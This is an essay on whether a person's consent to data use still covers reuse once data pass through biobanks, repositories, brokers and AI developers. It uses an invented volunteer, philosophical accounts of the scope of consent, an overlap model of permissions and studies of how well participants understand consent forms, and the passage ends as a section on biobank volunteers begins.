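# Whether Consent to Data Use Survives Reuse in AI Training

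## What consent is and how data reach an AI model

Some of the data that developers use to train artificial intelligence (AI) models come from people who provided them for a different reason, such as a patient answering a doctor's questions or a volunteer giving blood to a medical study. Usually these people agreed to something at the time. Before a developer uses the data for training, they may pass through several organisations that these people have never dealt with. Whether the original agreement can still justify the training depends partly on what consent is and partly on what happens to the data along the way.

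### What consent does

Consent is a person's act of permitting something that would otherwise wrong them. Pulling a patient's tooth is ordinary treatment if the patient agrees and assault if they don't. Hurd (1996), in *The Moral Magic of Consent*, compared this power to magic because a person can give someone else a right merely by deciding to. In a review of Peter Westen's *The Logic of Consent*, Hurd wrote that consent turns a trespass into a dinner party, and the commercial use of someone's name and likeness into a biography. The biography is the closest example to data use, since the writer takes only information.

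According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent*, one person consents to another person's doing a particular act, under a particular description of that act. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent*, a philosophical paper on how much a person has to understand for their consent to count, gives the example of a patient who lets a doctor draw blood. The patient has not let anyone else use a needle, or let the doctor do anything else, such as give a hug. Consent therefore has a scope, which is the uses, users, purposes and period that it permits. Whether the doctor could pass the permission to a colleague is a separate question, and every transfer of data raises the same question.

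Consent is valid only if the person is competent, free and adequately informed. Competence means the capacity to make the decision. Freedom rules out coercion. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually take coercion to mean getting a "yes" by threatening to leave the person much worse off if they refuse.

Information is the condition for consent that causes the most trouble once data are passed on. Many writers on medical ethics hold that a person must understand the main risks and purposes, so reading out a form is not enough. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* requires much less. A person must understand that they are giving consent, how to give or refuse it, and what they are consenting to, meaning how their rights against the other party will change. A person can fail to meet even these requirements. If a patient hears "May I draw your blood?"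 and imagines a sketch, the doctor has no permission to insert a needle. But the person asking and the person consenting need not imagine the same details. Someone who reads "I'm waiting in my car" and expects a red car has understood the message even if the car is white. So when a volunteer agrees to "research" and imagines a university laboratory, but the data end up with a software company, the validity of the consent depends largely on whether the volunteer misunderstood what they were agreeing to or only imagined a detail wrongly.

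People can also normally withdraw consent. Participants in medical research may withdraw at any point, and one justification in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is that they would otherwise be under the researchers' arbitrary control. The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) likewise lets people withdraw consent at any time (Pistilli and Trevelin, 2025, *Can AI be Consentful?*). Withdrawal removes permission for later uses but does not make earlier uses wrong.

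Using data can also be acceptable without consent. The GDPR recognises six legal grounds for handling personal data. Consent is the strictest, according to King and Meinhardt (2024) in *Rethinking Privacy in the AI Era*, and a company may instead rely on its "legitimate interest", roughly a business need that people's own interests do not outweigh. United States rules let ethics boards waive consent for some minimal-risk research. AI training that goes beyond what people consented to is therefore not necessarily wrong or unlawful, but the developer needs another justification for it.

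### Why biobanks met the problem first

A biobank is an organised store of human samples, such as blood or tissue, with information about the people they came from. Researchers reuse the samples and information over many years, including for topics that nobody had in mind at the start. *Fair Shares and Sharing Fairly*, a survey of public views on biobanking, counts this reuse among the advantages of sharing data.

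*Broad consent for biobanks is best* (Mikkelsen, Gjerris and colleagues, 2019) explains that before the debate about biobanks began in the 1990s, the norm in research on people was specific consent, meaning consent to one described study. Biobanks fit this norm badly because they recruit donors before most of the research is planned, so there is no particular study to describe when a donor signs. They may also keep samples for decades and supply dozens or hundreds of new projects a year. Most biobanks responded with some form of broad consent, a single agreement to a stated range of future uses under stated oversight. Other proposals let people choose among categories or answer again later.

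Arizona State University researchers collected blood from members of the Havasupai tribe to study diabetes, under a consent designed to cover any "behavioral/medical" research. The tribe later discovered that researchers had also used the samples for other purposes. The consent's wording was broad enough to cover those uses, but that did not settle the dispute for the people who had given blood. *The moral concerns of biobank donors*, a study of what makes people willing to donate, treats the case as an example of the controversy that arises when people become passive participants in research they know nothing about.

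At biobanks and public genetic repositories, a data access committee reads each request and checks that the consent permits the intended use. *Future-proofing genomic data and consent management* (Oliva, Kaphle and colleagues, 2024) describes this process as manual and hard to scale. A committee can also judge only the requests it receives, and an AI developer may get the data from somebody else.

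### From one volunteer to many models

An invented example makes the route easier to follow. Call the volunteer Ruth.

1. Ruth gives a hospital biobank a blood sample and answers questions about her diet, her smoking and her family's illnesses. The form she signs is for research into heart disease. Staff tell her that she can leave whenever she likes, and nobody mentions companies or AI.
2. The biobank is the first collector, the organisation to which Ruth gave both the data and the consent. It analyses the blood, including some of her genes, and replaces her name with a code. The blood stays in a freezer. From here on only files travel.
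3. The biobank places a copy of the files in a research repository, a shared archive for scientists elsewhere. A data use agreement, which is a contract, sets the conditions for anyone who takes a copy.
4. A company that assembles health datasets obtains the repository's copy and merges it with records from other places. It is an aggregator, and because it also licenses data about people with whom it has no direct relationship, it is a data broker too.
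5. A model developer licenses the merged files, cleans them and makes them into a training dataset.
6. The developer trains a model that estimates a person's risk of many diseases, of which heart disease is one.
7. Other firms take the finished model and train it a little further on data of their own, a step known as fine-tuning. One of them sells the result to insurers.

This sequence of holders and uses is a reuse chain, and each step in it is ordinary. *AI Supply Chains* (Hopkins, Cen and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical medical app that transcribes and summarises doctors' visits. One organisation supplies a general language model, and the app's developer fine-tunes it on datasets from two unrelated hospitals. The terms on which people gave their data also differ between sources. In brain research, according to *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (2026), some consents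 and data use agreements forbid attempts to re-identify people, others allow future research on health and disease in general, and a few allow commercial use. A merged dataset can easily contain records collected under different terms.

Two features of the chain matter for consent. First, data move by copying. After the repository sends Ruth's files to the company, the repository and the biobank still have them, so by the end at least five organisations hold either her record or a model trained on it. Second, Hopkins and colleagues observe that an organisation generally knows its direct suppliers but seldom the whole network behind them.

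In *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain*, Jewitt, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026) started from the 1,922,385 models listed in August 2025 on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models and datasets. They kept those that at least one user had "liked" and added the models from which these descended, 152,246 in all. They could link only 39,942, about a quarter, to an identifiable training dataset, even though they accepted datasets declared by an ancestor model. The count covers models of every kind, so it does not measure how often consent gets lost. It does suggest that someone trying to trace a finished model back to the people whose data trained it will usually be unable to identify the training data.

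Some personal data are used in AI without anyone having consented. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across Europe. Its *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024) distinguishes first-party data, which an organisation collects from the people concerned, from third-party data, which it gets from a broker or by copying web pages in bulk. As Pistilli and Trevelin recount, the facial recognition company Clearview AI gathered billions of photographs from social media and other sites without telling the people in them, so those people had not consented to the collection.

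### What training does to the records

Many AI models are neural networks, which are layers of simple units joined by connections. Each connection has a weight, a number that sets how strongly one unit affects the next. During training, a computer feeds in a record, compares the model's output with the right answer, and shifts the weights slightly to bring the output closer. For Ruth's record, the input might be her blood measurements and the right answer whether she has high blood pressure. The computer repeats this for every record in the dataset, often several times. The result is a long list of weights, which the developer can copy, sell or post online without sharing any records. Deleting Ruth's record from the dataset after training doesn't change the weights. Hopkins and colleagues compare the trained model to a blended soup, because nobody can easily tell from it which data went in.

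Some of Ruth's data may remain in the trained model. The EDPB holds that information from the training data, including personal data, may remain "absorbed" in the weights, and that in some cases people can extract it. *An Investigation of Memorization Risk in Healthcare Foundation Models* (Tonekaboni, Fallahpour and colleagues, 2025) presents tests that distinguish useful general learning from memorisation of particular patients in models trained on patients' records. In November 2025, in a case that the picture agency Getty Images brought against the AI company Stability AI, the British judge Justice Joanna Smith found that training on photographs alters a model's weights but that the finished model stores none of them (SiliconANGLE, 2025). Getty has permission to appeal, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The ruling need not conflict with the EDPB's position, because the judge was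 deciding what counts as a copy in copyright law, while the EDPB was asking whether someone could get facts about a person out of a model by reasonable means. For example, someone might be able to learn that Ruth smokes from a model that contains no copy of her record.

### Identified, de-identified and anonymous data

Identified data carry a name or another direct identifier, such as a patient number. De-identified data have had those identifiers removed but may still be traceable to a person. Under the GDPR, data are anonymous only if nobody can identify the person by any means reasonably likely to be used. The GDPR does not apply to anonymous data, so mislabeling a de-identified dataset as "anonymous" has legal consequences.

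Ruth's files are de-identified, but her genetic data make them hard to anonymize fully. Oliva and colleagues describe attacks that link a genome to public information such as family history, and others that reveal whether a particular person took part in a study. They judge that masking rare genetic variants does not protect people enough.

Text has become easier to trace too. Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) showed in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* that a language model with internet access could re-identify people from pseudonymous profiles and conversations. The people were users of the forum Hacker News and participants in an interview project by the AI company Anthropic. The model identified them with high precision, doing work that would take a human investigator hours. The researchers also built a method for matching people across two databases, in which the model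 picks out identifying details, searches for similar profiles and reasons about the best candidates. These experiments used free text, so they provide little evidence about a table of blood measurements, but they weaken the assumption that a record is safe because tracing it would be too much work.

Removing names also doesn't address objections to what the data are used for. Mikkelsen and colleagues distinguish the harm a leak can do from the violation of a participant's values, as when someone's sample is used in research they oppose. Better de-identification makes harm from a leak less likely, but if Ruth objects to helping insurers, her objection is the same whether or not her name is on the file.

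### What "survive" could mean

When people ask whether Ruth's consent survives all this, they may have any of three things in mind.

They may be asking about coverage, that is, whether the permission she gave still includes the last use. Whatever she feels now, the answer depends on what she and the biobank understood by "research into heart disease", and on whether any later holder of the data could acquire a permission that she gave to the biobank.

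They may mean acceptance, which is whether Ruth would agree to the use if somebody explained it to her. She might be delighted that her record helped to train a model that predicts heart attacks, even though her form didn't cover that use. In the Havasupai case, the form was broad enough to cover the research, but people did not accept the research. Any claim about what a person would accept is also a guess until someone asks them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes the claim that a person did consent from the claim that they would have, and some bioethicists regard "presumed consent" as a fiction when people offer it in place of actual consent.

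Or they may mean control, which is whether Ruth can still end the use of her data. She can tell the biobank that she is leaving, and it can delete its own copy. But the biobank may not know that the company has a copy, and the company may not know who Ruth is. Once a developer has trained a model, according to Pistilli and Trevelin, removing a person's influence is technically hard and may be impossible at scale. Ruth can lose control even where coverage and acceptance hold, with every use so far falling within the form and Ruth happy with all of them. Yet she agreed on the understanding that she could leave whenever she liked, as the staff had told her.

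## Whether permission can be passed from one holder to the next

Ruth gave her permission to a hospital biobank. The biobank passed her record to a repository, which passed it to a company, which passed it to a developer that trains a model on it. Only the biobank has ever dealt with her. Whether her permission covers the developer depends first on how much she permitted, and then on whether a holder can pass a permission on.

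### What fixes the scope of a consent

Suppose someone lends a friend their summer house. May the friend bring a dog? Woodard uses this example in *Review of Tom Dougherty, The Scope of Consent* to explain three accounts of the scope of consent that the philosopher Tom Dougherty compares in *The Scope of Consent* (2021).

On the mental account, whether permission can be passed on depends on what the owner intended. Consent matters because it lets people control what others may do to them and their property, and they would have little control if someone else's interpretation decided what they had consented to. In *Consent Does Not Require Communication*, Alexander, Hurd and Westen defend a view of this kind, on which consent is an attitude that changes what others may do even if the person never expresses it.

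The successful communication account also requires the friend to have understood that the owner meant to allow the dog, so unspoken willingness is not enough. *Understanding, Communication, and Consent* takes roughly this view, since it requires both sides to share an understanding of what will change between them.

Dougherty rejects both and defends an evidential account, partly because people can permit things they never intended to permit. In Woodard's version, the owner says "Please, bring your dog!" while believing that the friend has a golden retriever. The dog is a Labrador, and the owner would privately rather not have Labradors in the house. Woodard and Dougherty think the friend may still bring it, because what the owner publicly said counts for more than the private reservation. On Dougherty's account, a consent covers an act if the evidence sufficiently supports reading the person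 as intending it to cover that act. That evidence includes what the recipient already has and what they would find by making the enquiries they ought to make, such as asking the owner. How much evidence is enough depends partly on what would happen if the recipient got it wrong.

Ruth agreed to "research into heart disease" and heard nothing about companies. Suppose she was picturing doctors at the hospital. On the mental account, her consent covers a company's research only if her intention was general enough to include it, something like "whoever is studying heart disease". On the communication account, it covers companies only if she and the staff both took "research" to include commercial research. The evidential account leaves more room for argument. The biobank could point out that biobanks commonly share files with outside scientists and that many volunteers know this. But Ruth was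 in the building when she signed, so the staff could easily have asked her about companies.

Being unable to ask Ruth anything doesn't help the developer's case. Dougherty's principle requires evidence in favour of the permissive reading, and a developer that has never seen the form and doesn't know what staff told her has very little. The principle also requires that the person has not revoked consent. Ichikawa (2022), in *Abstract Methods, Duties of Care, and the Scope of Consent*, agrees with Dougherty that someone can revoke consent without the other side noticing. If Ruth tells the biobank that she wants every use to stop, the developer loses whatever permission it had, even if nobody tells the developer.

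Ichikawa's main objection is that Dougherty conflates having consent with having checked for it. Suppose a man asks his neighbour whether he can use her back yard tomorrow, and a passing train drowns out her yes. Ichikawa thinks that she has consented and that the man should still check. On Dougherty's account, her consent doesn't cover the visit because the man's evidence is too weak. Ichikawa also thinks the account has some implausible results. A fully licensed doctor who trained abroad and works among xenophobic patients would have to find out whether each of them objects to foreign degrees, or else the operation would count as an assault.

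For data, this disagreement affects what kind of wrong a careless developer commits. Either it used Ruth's record without consent, or it had her consent but recklessly failed to find out whether it did. Both philosophers would want it to check. Woodard makes the more practical complaint that applying the principle requires people to weigh conventions, past dealings, personality and stakes, which makes real disputes very hard to settle. This is probably less of a problem at a biobank than between friends. Nobody can weigh the personalities of thousands of volunteers, so the evidence is mostly the form, the leaflet and what staff said.

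### Waiver, licence or trust

Even when it is clear what Ruth allowed, whether the biobank can pass her permission to anyone else depends on what kind of act consent to data use is. There are at least three ways to understand that act.

*Rethinking informed consent in bioethics* (Manson and O'Neill, 2007) treats consent as a waiver of an obligation. A review of the book, *Neil C. Manson and Onora O'Neill* (2008), gives the example of the obligation not to cut other people, which a patient waives so that a surgeon can operate. Open heart surgery calls for a more demanding consent than a pulse check because the patient is waiving a weightier obligation. On this view, Ruth released the biobank from its obligation not to take her blood and study it. Everyone else's obligations to her did not change, just as a patient who lets one surgeon operate doesn't give a stranger the right to do so.

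A waiver need not name each recipient, though. Manson and O'Neill argue that consent can never be fully specific, and according to the review, they see a problem in researchers possibly having to return to the original participants each time they reuse samples. Ruth could waive an obligation for "heart researchers at any university", but only people in that group could rely on her waiver.

A licence, by contrast, can let permission be passed on. The owner of a song or a piece of software gives someone the right to use it, and may include a right to sublicense, which means granting the same right to others. With that clause, permission can pass through any number of hands without anybody going back to the owner. Commercial data practice looks a lot like this. Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, notes that all but a few privacy policies include a clause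 allowing the company's data to pass to a new owner in a takeover. She criticises companies for announcing their entitlement to data in policies that don't give people real control, and then treating the data as property. Businesses usually negotiate the licences between them, but Ruth negotiated nothing and her form had no clause about passing rights on, so the biobank would struggle to show that she gave it a power to sublicense.

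The last way to understand permission is as trust. Biobanks that use broad consent often rely on this idea. *Consent, ethics and genetic biobanks* describes such consent as agreement to a system of governance, in which the volunteer gives control to a group that decides on projects. *‘It is an entrustment’*, on genomic research in sub-Saharan Africa, has the same idea in its title. An institution that people trust with data may share them, since sharing can be part of looking after them well, but it remains responsible for what happens next. So Ruth's permission could reach the repository as long as the biobank can still find out what the repository does and stop it. If a company takes a copy and the biobank never learns of it, nobody Ruth trusted controls how that copy is used.

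Of the three, trust seems closest to what happened to Ruth, who relied on hospital staff's assurance that she could leave. The contracts further along the chain look like licences. This mismatch causes much of the trouble, because a developer reading a licence will naturally assume that somebody at the start of the chain granted one.

### The overlap model

A simple model makes it possible to check a chain step by step. Let a "use" be a full description of who does what with a record, for what purpose and during what period. Write *R* for the set of uses that Ruth permitted. Number the holders in order: the biobank is 1, the repository 2, the company 3 and the developer 4. Each holder attaches terms when it passes the files on, and *T*ₖ is the set of uses that holder *k*'s terms allow. The uses permitted at holder *n* are then the overlap of all these sets:

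$$P_n = R \cap T_1 \cap T_2 \cap \dots \cap T_{n-1}$$

The biobank has no earlier holder, so its permitted uses are just *R*. Each later transfer adds one more set to the overlap. Adding a set can shrink the overlap or leave it unchanged but can't enlarge it, so permission can't grow as data move along the chain. An old legal maxim similarly holds that nobody can give what they do not have. If a later holder wants broader permission, somebody has to go back to Ruth for it.

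A use includes a user, so the three pictures of consent differ in whom *R* covers. If Ruth's consent was a waiver for the biobank alone, the overlap is already empty at the repository. If it was a licence with a right to sublicense, *R* covers anyone the biobank admits. If it was an act of trust, *R* covers holders only while they work under the biobank's supervision.

This example uses the most generous plausible reading of Ruth's consent, that she allowed anyone, including companies, to do research into heart disease, to show whether permission passes along the chain. Ruth and the terms in the table are invented.

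| Holder | Terms on which it received the files | Uses left in the overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Biobank | Ruth's form: research into heart disease | Research into heart disease |
| Repository | Research into heart disease, by trained researchers, with no attempt to identify anyone | Research into heart disease, by trained researchers, with no attempt to identify anyone |
| Company | Any health research | Same as for the repository |
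| Model developer | Any lawful purpose | Same as for the repository |

The developer's model estimates the risk of many diseases. Predicting heart disease may fall within the overlap if the people doing it are trained researchers and building a product counts as research. Predicting diabetes or dementia from her record falls outside it, as does training a model to price insurance, which isn't research.

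Yet every holder in the table may believe that it is complying. The repository follows the biobank's agreement. The company sees that the repository's terms allow "any health research" and builds a health dataset. The developer sees that the company's licence allows "any lawful purpose" and trains its model. The usual error is that each holder checks only the previous holder's terms. The developer, for example, compares its plans with *T*₃ when it should compare them with the whole overlap.

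Checking one step back would be enough if no holder widened the terms when passing data on. Here the repository widened them, perhaps because it uses one standard agreement for all its datasets, and the company widened them again. After the first widening, a holder cannot discover the problem by reading its own contract. It needs Ruth's form, or at least a reliable summary that travels with the files.

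Merging records with different permissions narrows how they can be used. Suppose the company adds the record of another volunteer, Daniel, who agreed only to research into diabetes. A developer that trains one model on the merged file uses both records for the same purpose. A model of heart disease goes beyond Daniel's permission, a model of diabetes goes beyond Ruth's, and a model of both diseases goes beyond each of them. The whole file can be used only for purposes that everyone in it agreed to, so one narrow consent can rule out a use for a million records. The company can avoid this by leaving out the records of people who didn't agree to a given use, provided that it still knows which permissions belong to which records.

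The same data can also reach a holder by two routes. If the developer got a second copy directly from the biobank on better terms, it could rely on those terms. Its use would still have to stay within *R*, because every route starts with Ruth.

The model simplifies a lot. "Research into heart disease" is imprecise, and the three accounts of scope would set its limits differently. The overlap also doesn't distinguish between wrongs against different people. If the repository bans commercial use and Ruth would have allowed it, a company that ignores the ban breaks its agreement with the repository without doing anything Ruth refused. The model covers only permission, so it can't show that a use outside the overlap is wrong all things considered.

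### Uses that nobody could describe

The model takes *R* as given, but settling what *R* contains can be difficult. *AI, big data, and the future of consent* (Andreotta, Kirkham and Rizzi, 2021) calls one such difficulty the "re-purposed data problem" ("re-repurposed" in the abstract). New algorithms can extract unexpected information from old datasets. People who agree to share data therefore can't judge the risk, since the risky use may not exist yet.

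People who share data may not foresee how others will use it, and some uses are harder to guess than others. Someone who shares a postcode may want to take it back after learning that insurers can use it to set premiums. Someone who lets friends see her Facebook likes may not agree to a third party using them to predict her sexual orientation, politics or intelligence. Someone who shares their location with a phone app to check the weather probably isn't thinking of data brokers. Reporters at the *New York Times* obtained a leaked file of more than 50 billion location records from over 12 million American phones, covering 2016 and 2017.

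Andreotta and colleagues treat consent as an everyday form of risk assessment. A passenger accepts a lift knowing that cars sometimes crash. If she then learns that the driver is drunk, her earlier consent no longer holds. They argue that repurposing data in ways that bring new risks likewise requires new consent.

This seems right for the location data, but it doesn't follow that every unforeseen use falls outside the original consent. Ruth couldn't have foreseen which statistical method a heart researcher would use ten years later, but it would be odd if her consent failed for that reason. She agreed to a type of activity, which can include new methods of doing it. The phone users agreed to something like "show me the weather", which doesn't include selling their movements. AI training is hard to classify because it can be described either way. Training a model to find early signs of heart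 failure looks like a new method of heart research, while training a general risk model looks like a different activity that uses the same blood measurements. Data protection law has its own test for a new purpose, which may give a different answer.

The problem can also arise without any transfer. If the biobank itself used Ruth's file to build an insurance product, that use would still be outside *R*.

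### When consent is only one of the conditions

Nissenbaum argues that privacy consists in information flowing appropriately, a theory she calls contextual integrity. She rejects the assumption that a person's permission is what mainly matters. People constantly share personal information without losing privacy, as when a tenant gives a landlord details of their finances. Whether a flow is appropriate depends on the norms of the social setting, such as healthcare, education or friendship. Each norm has five parameters: whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what type of information it is, and the "transmission principle", meaning the condition under which it flows. Consent is one transmission principle, and others include sharing in confidence, sharing because the law requires it, and selling.

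When Ruth tells the biobank that she smokes, she is both subject and sender, medical researchers are the recipients, and the condition is her consent to heart research. When the company licenses the same fact to the developer, the sender, recipient and condition change, but the subject and type of information don't, so the record itself would look the same. Nissenbaum makes a similar point about Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data. People were angry about who had ended up with the data as well as about the bypassed consent.

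Nissenbaum starts with a presumption in favour of existing norms, but a flow that breaks them can still be justified. She compares the old flow with the new one by looking at the interests of the people affected, wider ethical and political values, and the purposes of the setting. In healthcare, patients who fear that information will leak may lie to doctors or stay away, which harms them and sometimes other people. The purposes of healthcare can also support sharing against a patient's wishes, for example with officials trying to contain a disease. So on this theory consent is sometimes unnecessary and often insufficient.

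Nissenbaum's five parameters do not fully cover AI training, because they describe the movement of data and training is a use. The biobank in the insurance example moves no data. The computer scientist Anupam Datta has urged Nissenbaum to add use as a parameter, and she writes that she is increasingly persuaded. She reasons that one company can get another's data by buying the whole business, even where rules restrict data flows between the two.

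Nissenbaum also considers information that companies infer. Suppose a medical insurer acquires a fitness-tracking company's data, including users' weight, step counts and eating habits, and uses it to predict heart disease. Under what she calls the prevailing logic, the loose conditions attached to the step counts carry over to the predictions. She thinks this is backwards, because heart disease normally comes under strict medical confidentiality, and the possibility of inferring it may be a reason to tighten the rules on step counts. On her view, permission to hold Ruth's measurements doesn't settle who may hold the predictions a model makes from them.

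Diamantis (2025), in *The Danger of Contextual Integrity*, worries about courts adopting the theory. Judges would have to choose a comparable older setting, identify its norms and decide whether a departure from them serves the setting's goals. Diamantis expects well-funded companies that are often in court to win most of these arguments, however fair the judge. Google, for example, might defend sharing people's search histories by persuading a court that the sharing helped those people with their research. Other critics, including Michael Birnhack and James Rule, had already complained that people applying the theory could reach different conclusions. The worry seems serious for health data, because almost any developer can say that its model advances health. Diamantis doesn't propose an alternative and allows that every other theory may be worse. The overlap model at least gives a company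 less to argue about, but it can't explain what is wrong with a harmful use that somebody actually agreed to.

### What one person's consent reveals about others

A person's permission can also affect people who were never asked. Barocas and Nissenbaum (2014), in *Big Data's End Run Around Procedural Privacy Protections*, call this the tyranny of the minority. Their main example is the American retailer Target, which knew that a small number of its customers were pregnant because they had signed up for its baby shower registry. Analysts found distinctive habits in these women's purchases and searched for the same habits in other customers' purchases. Target could then estimate which other customers were pregnant without asking them.

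Barocas and Nissenbaum conclude that refusing consent protects people less as the group that agrees comes closer to being a representative sample, because a company can then infer undisclosed facts from things it can easily observe. If Ruth refuses and ten thousand similar people agree, the developer can still build its model, and an insurer that knows Ruth's age, weight and shopping habits can still use it on her. Ruth's own consent can also affect other people. She answered questions about her family's illnesses, so her file contains facts about relatives who signed nothing.

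It's less clear that these inferences wrong anyone. Doctors routinely estimate a patient's risk from studies of other people, and few patients would say that those studies needed their consent. The Target case seems objectionable because a shop used the inference on customers who hadn't chosen to share that information. If so, the objection is to how the model was applied, and getting proper consent for the training data wouldn't answer it. Barocas and Nissenbaum draw a similar lesson from medicine. Before a patient sees a consent form, an ethics committee has usually decided that the study is worthwhile and its risks are reasonable, so the signature "is not the sole gatekeeper of welfare". Commercial uses of data often have no such committee, so consent has to protect people without that prior review.

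### Reuse without consent

Porsdam Mann, Savulescu and Sahakian (2016) argue in *Facilitating the ethical use of health data for the benefit of society* that much research on existing medical records should not require consent. If they are right, a use outside the overlap is not always a problem.

Part of their argument concerns research quality. People who agree to share their records differ from people who don't. A review of 17 studies found differences in age, sex, race, education, income and health, with no pattern that researchers could correct for. Only about half of patients agreed in the studies covered by a later review. When Hamburg's cancer registry began to require consent, registrations fell by 70% and research using the registry stopped.

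This is slightly in tension with the argument about inference. Barocas and Nissenbaum warn that the few who agree can represent everybody, while Porsdam Mann and colleagues warn that they can't. Both can be true because shops and researchers need different things from the data. A shop profits from a pregnancy score that is right somewhat more often than chance, but a small bias can give researchers a false answer about whether a drug causes harm.

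The moral part of the argument rests on the duty of easy rescue. The philosopher Peter Singer gives the example of a passer-by who sees a child drowning in a shallow pond and ought to wade in, even if it means getting muddy clothes. Porsdam Mann and colleagues extend this to groups, arguing that if many people can together produce a large benefit with little sacrifice from each, each of them ought to contribute. If everyone could easily post a few millilitres of blood, and this would end a shortage, everyone should. Sharing a medical record takes even less effort, so the burden is almost entirely risk.

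Porsdam Mann and colleagues estimate the risk of a data breach from American figures. Breaches at healthcare providers involved about 68,700 records a year, a 0.02% chance per person. They compare this with the yearly chance of injury on the roads, about 0.7%, which people accept as part of ordinary life. But breaches from all sources involved about 1.07 million records a year, or roughly 0.33% of the population, and most of these came from businesses that manage data for healthcare providers. Porsdam Mann and colleagues exclude these businesses because they don't carry out health research and would have lost the records anyway. That is reasonable for research inside a secure hospital system, but much less so for a reuse chain, which consists largely of businesses that store and manage data and where each new copy is another place records can leak from. Even 0.33% is below the risk of road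 injury, so including these breaches weakens the argument for long chains without refuting it.

Ploug (2020), in *In Defence of informed consent for health record research*, replies that their principle isn't about rescue, because it refers to large benefits and rescue means preventing harm. Nobody has a duty to buy an inflatable unicorn for a child who is happily bathing in a pond, even if it costs little and delights the child. Research may also find nothing, or lead to treatments that few people can afford. *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development* likewise sets out a strict version of the rule of rescue, which applies only in accident-like situations where immediate action is the only way to prevent serious loss. Training a model on old records rarely meets that condition. Ploug accepts a looser duty to help others, but people may choose how to fulfil it, so they may decline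 to give data.

Ploug also argues that privacy breaches are only some of the harms. Between 12% and 15% of patients already hold back information from health staff because of worries about privacy, and may get worse treatment as a result. Research can also add to the stigma of a condition such as obesity, for instance by calculating what obese people cost the health system, and perfect anonymity wouldn't prevent this. The point about stigma is a good one, but it's a weak argument for asking each person for consent, because if enough other people agree, the study goes ahead and the stigma affects those who refused as well. Ploug answers that people who can refuse can also protest and persuade others to refuse. Still, a committee that can stop the study would protect them more directly than individual consent.

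The two sides disagree less about ethics committees than they seem to. Andreotta and colleagues, who are worried about repurposing, note that Australian ethics committees can release data for new medical research without fresh consent if the risk is minimal and asking would be impractical. They want similar bodies to review technology companies' data policies. Porsdam Mann and colleagues want consent where the risk is more than minimal and asking is practicable. They propose a national authority to judge hard cases and compensate people harmed by breaches. They also want serious efforts to inform the public, citing care.data, a British scheme to collect records from family doctors. A leaflet about the scheme was meant to reach 99% of households, but fewer than a third of respondents to a BBC poll said they had received it. The scheme was suspended after opposition from doctors and the public.

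Anyone who accepts this argument concedes that consent did not survive the reuse. The justification rests on low risk and public benefit, and it would be just as strong if Ruth had never signed anything. It also covers only a particular use by a particular holder. A university that studies a drug's side effects in a secure facility may meet the conditions, but it can't pass that justification on with the files, because the next holder has different security and aims. In the overlap model's terms, each holder inherits limits from the holders before it and has to justify any exception for itself. The insurers' model would fail on the first question Porsdam Mann and colleagues ask, whether the research has significant value for public health or medicine.

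Their argument is also about records that hospitals would hold anyway. Ruth's file exists because she volunteered, and staff told her she could leave whenever she liked. Even if she has a duty to help with medical research, the biobank still made her a promise, and later holders have her data only because she relied on it.

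## What people understand when they agree

Ruth relied on what the hospital staff told her, but nobody checked how she understood it. This matters to every later holder of her file, because sharing it doesn't give her any understanding she lacked when she signed. Researchers have tested people in her position many times, usually with a quiz some time after they agreed. Most participants know that they can withdraw, but far fewer know that their data may be shared with others.

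### Patients in clinical trials

Most of this research concerns clinical trials. *Participants' understanding of informed consent in clinical trials over three decades* (Tam, Huy and colleagues, 2015) combined 103 studies of 8 to 1,789 people each and calculated the average share of participants who understood each part of what they had agreed to.

| What participants understood | Average share | 95% confidence interval |
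|---|---|---|
| They could withdraw at any time | 75.8% | 70.6–80.3% |
| Taking part was voluntary | 74.7% | 67.9–80.5% |
| The study's purpose | 69.6% | 63.5–75.1% |
| Risks and side effects | 67.0% | 57.4–75.4% |
| Confidentiality | 66.2% | 55.3–75.7% |
| Could name at least one risk | 54.9% | 43.3–65.0% |
| Chance decided which treatment they got | 52.1% | 41.3–62.7% |

Results varied widely around these averages, partly because researchers asked different questions at different times. Participants who had to answer in their own words did worse on the purpose of the study, the right to withdraw and whether taking part was voluntary than those who picked from a list. Fewer people could name a risk when they were quizzed later. Some researchers asked within an hour of the signature, and one team waited until about five years after the trial.

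A low score on a comprehension test may only mean that someone forgot. A patient who can't describe her operation a year later may have understood it at the time, and forgetting doesn't cancel her consent. A high score can mislead too. In *Video consent is preferred over written informed consent in pediatric rheumatology research*, participants got about 90% of the factual questions right, but only about 35% of them correctly answered the one question that required an inference. One question is weak evidence, but it suggests that people might be able to repeat what a form says without seeing what follows from it. For example, someone could know that a biobank "shares data with approved researchers" without realizing that those researchers might work for a company.

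Tam and colleagues found no improvement in participants' understanding over 30 years. They suggest that trials may have become harder to explain or that researchers haven't tried hard enough, but they also say their analysis may have been too weak to detect a change.

A later review, Pietrzykowski and Smilowska's *The reality of informed consent* (2021), provides little independent confirmation of Tam's findings, because 12 of its 14 studies are also among Tam's 103. It included only studies whose questionnaires tested knowledge instead of asking people whether they felt informed. Its discussion reports 69.6% for understanding a study's purpose and 54.9% for naming a risk as its own results, but these are Tam's averages. The review concludes that participants understand little, although some of the studies it lists found better understanding. In a trial in Botswana, for example, 87% to 94%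 of participants answered correctly about risks.

Understanding varied widely across the studies in one review. In a malaria vaccine trial in Mali, 85% of urban participants knew that taking part was voluntary, against 21% of rural participants. Only 44% of participants in that trial understood what would happen if they withdrew. Over half of the patients in an Argentine study rated their knowledge as high, but only 14% scored high.

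### What biobank volunteers know about sharing

Someone joining a drug trial mainly needs to know what will happen to their body, but Ruth's blood test was over in a minute, and she needed to know about the data. The closest studies to her situation come from a long American project on biobank consent, led by Laura Beskow.

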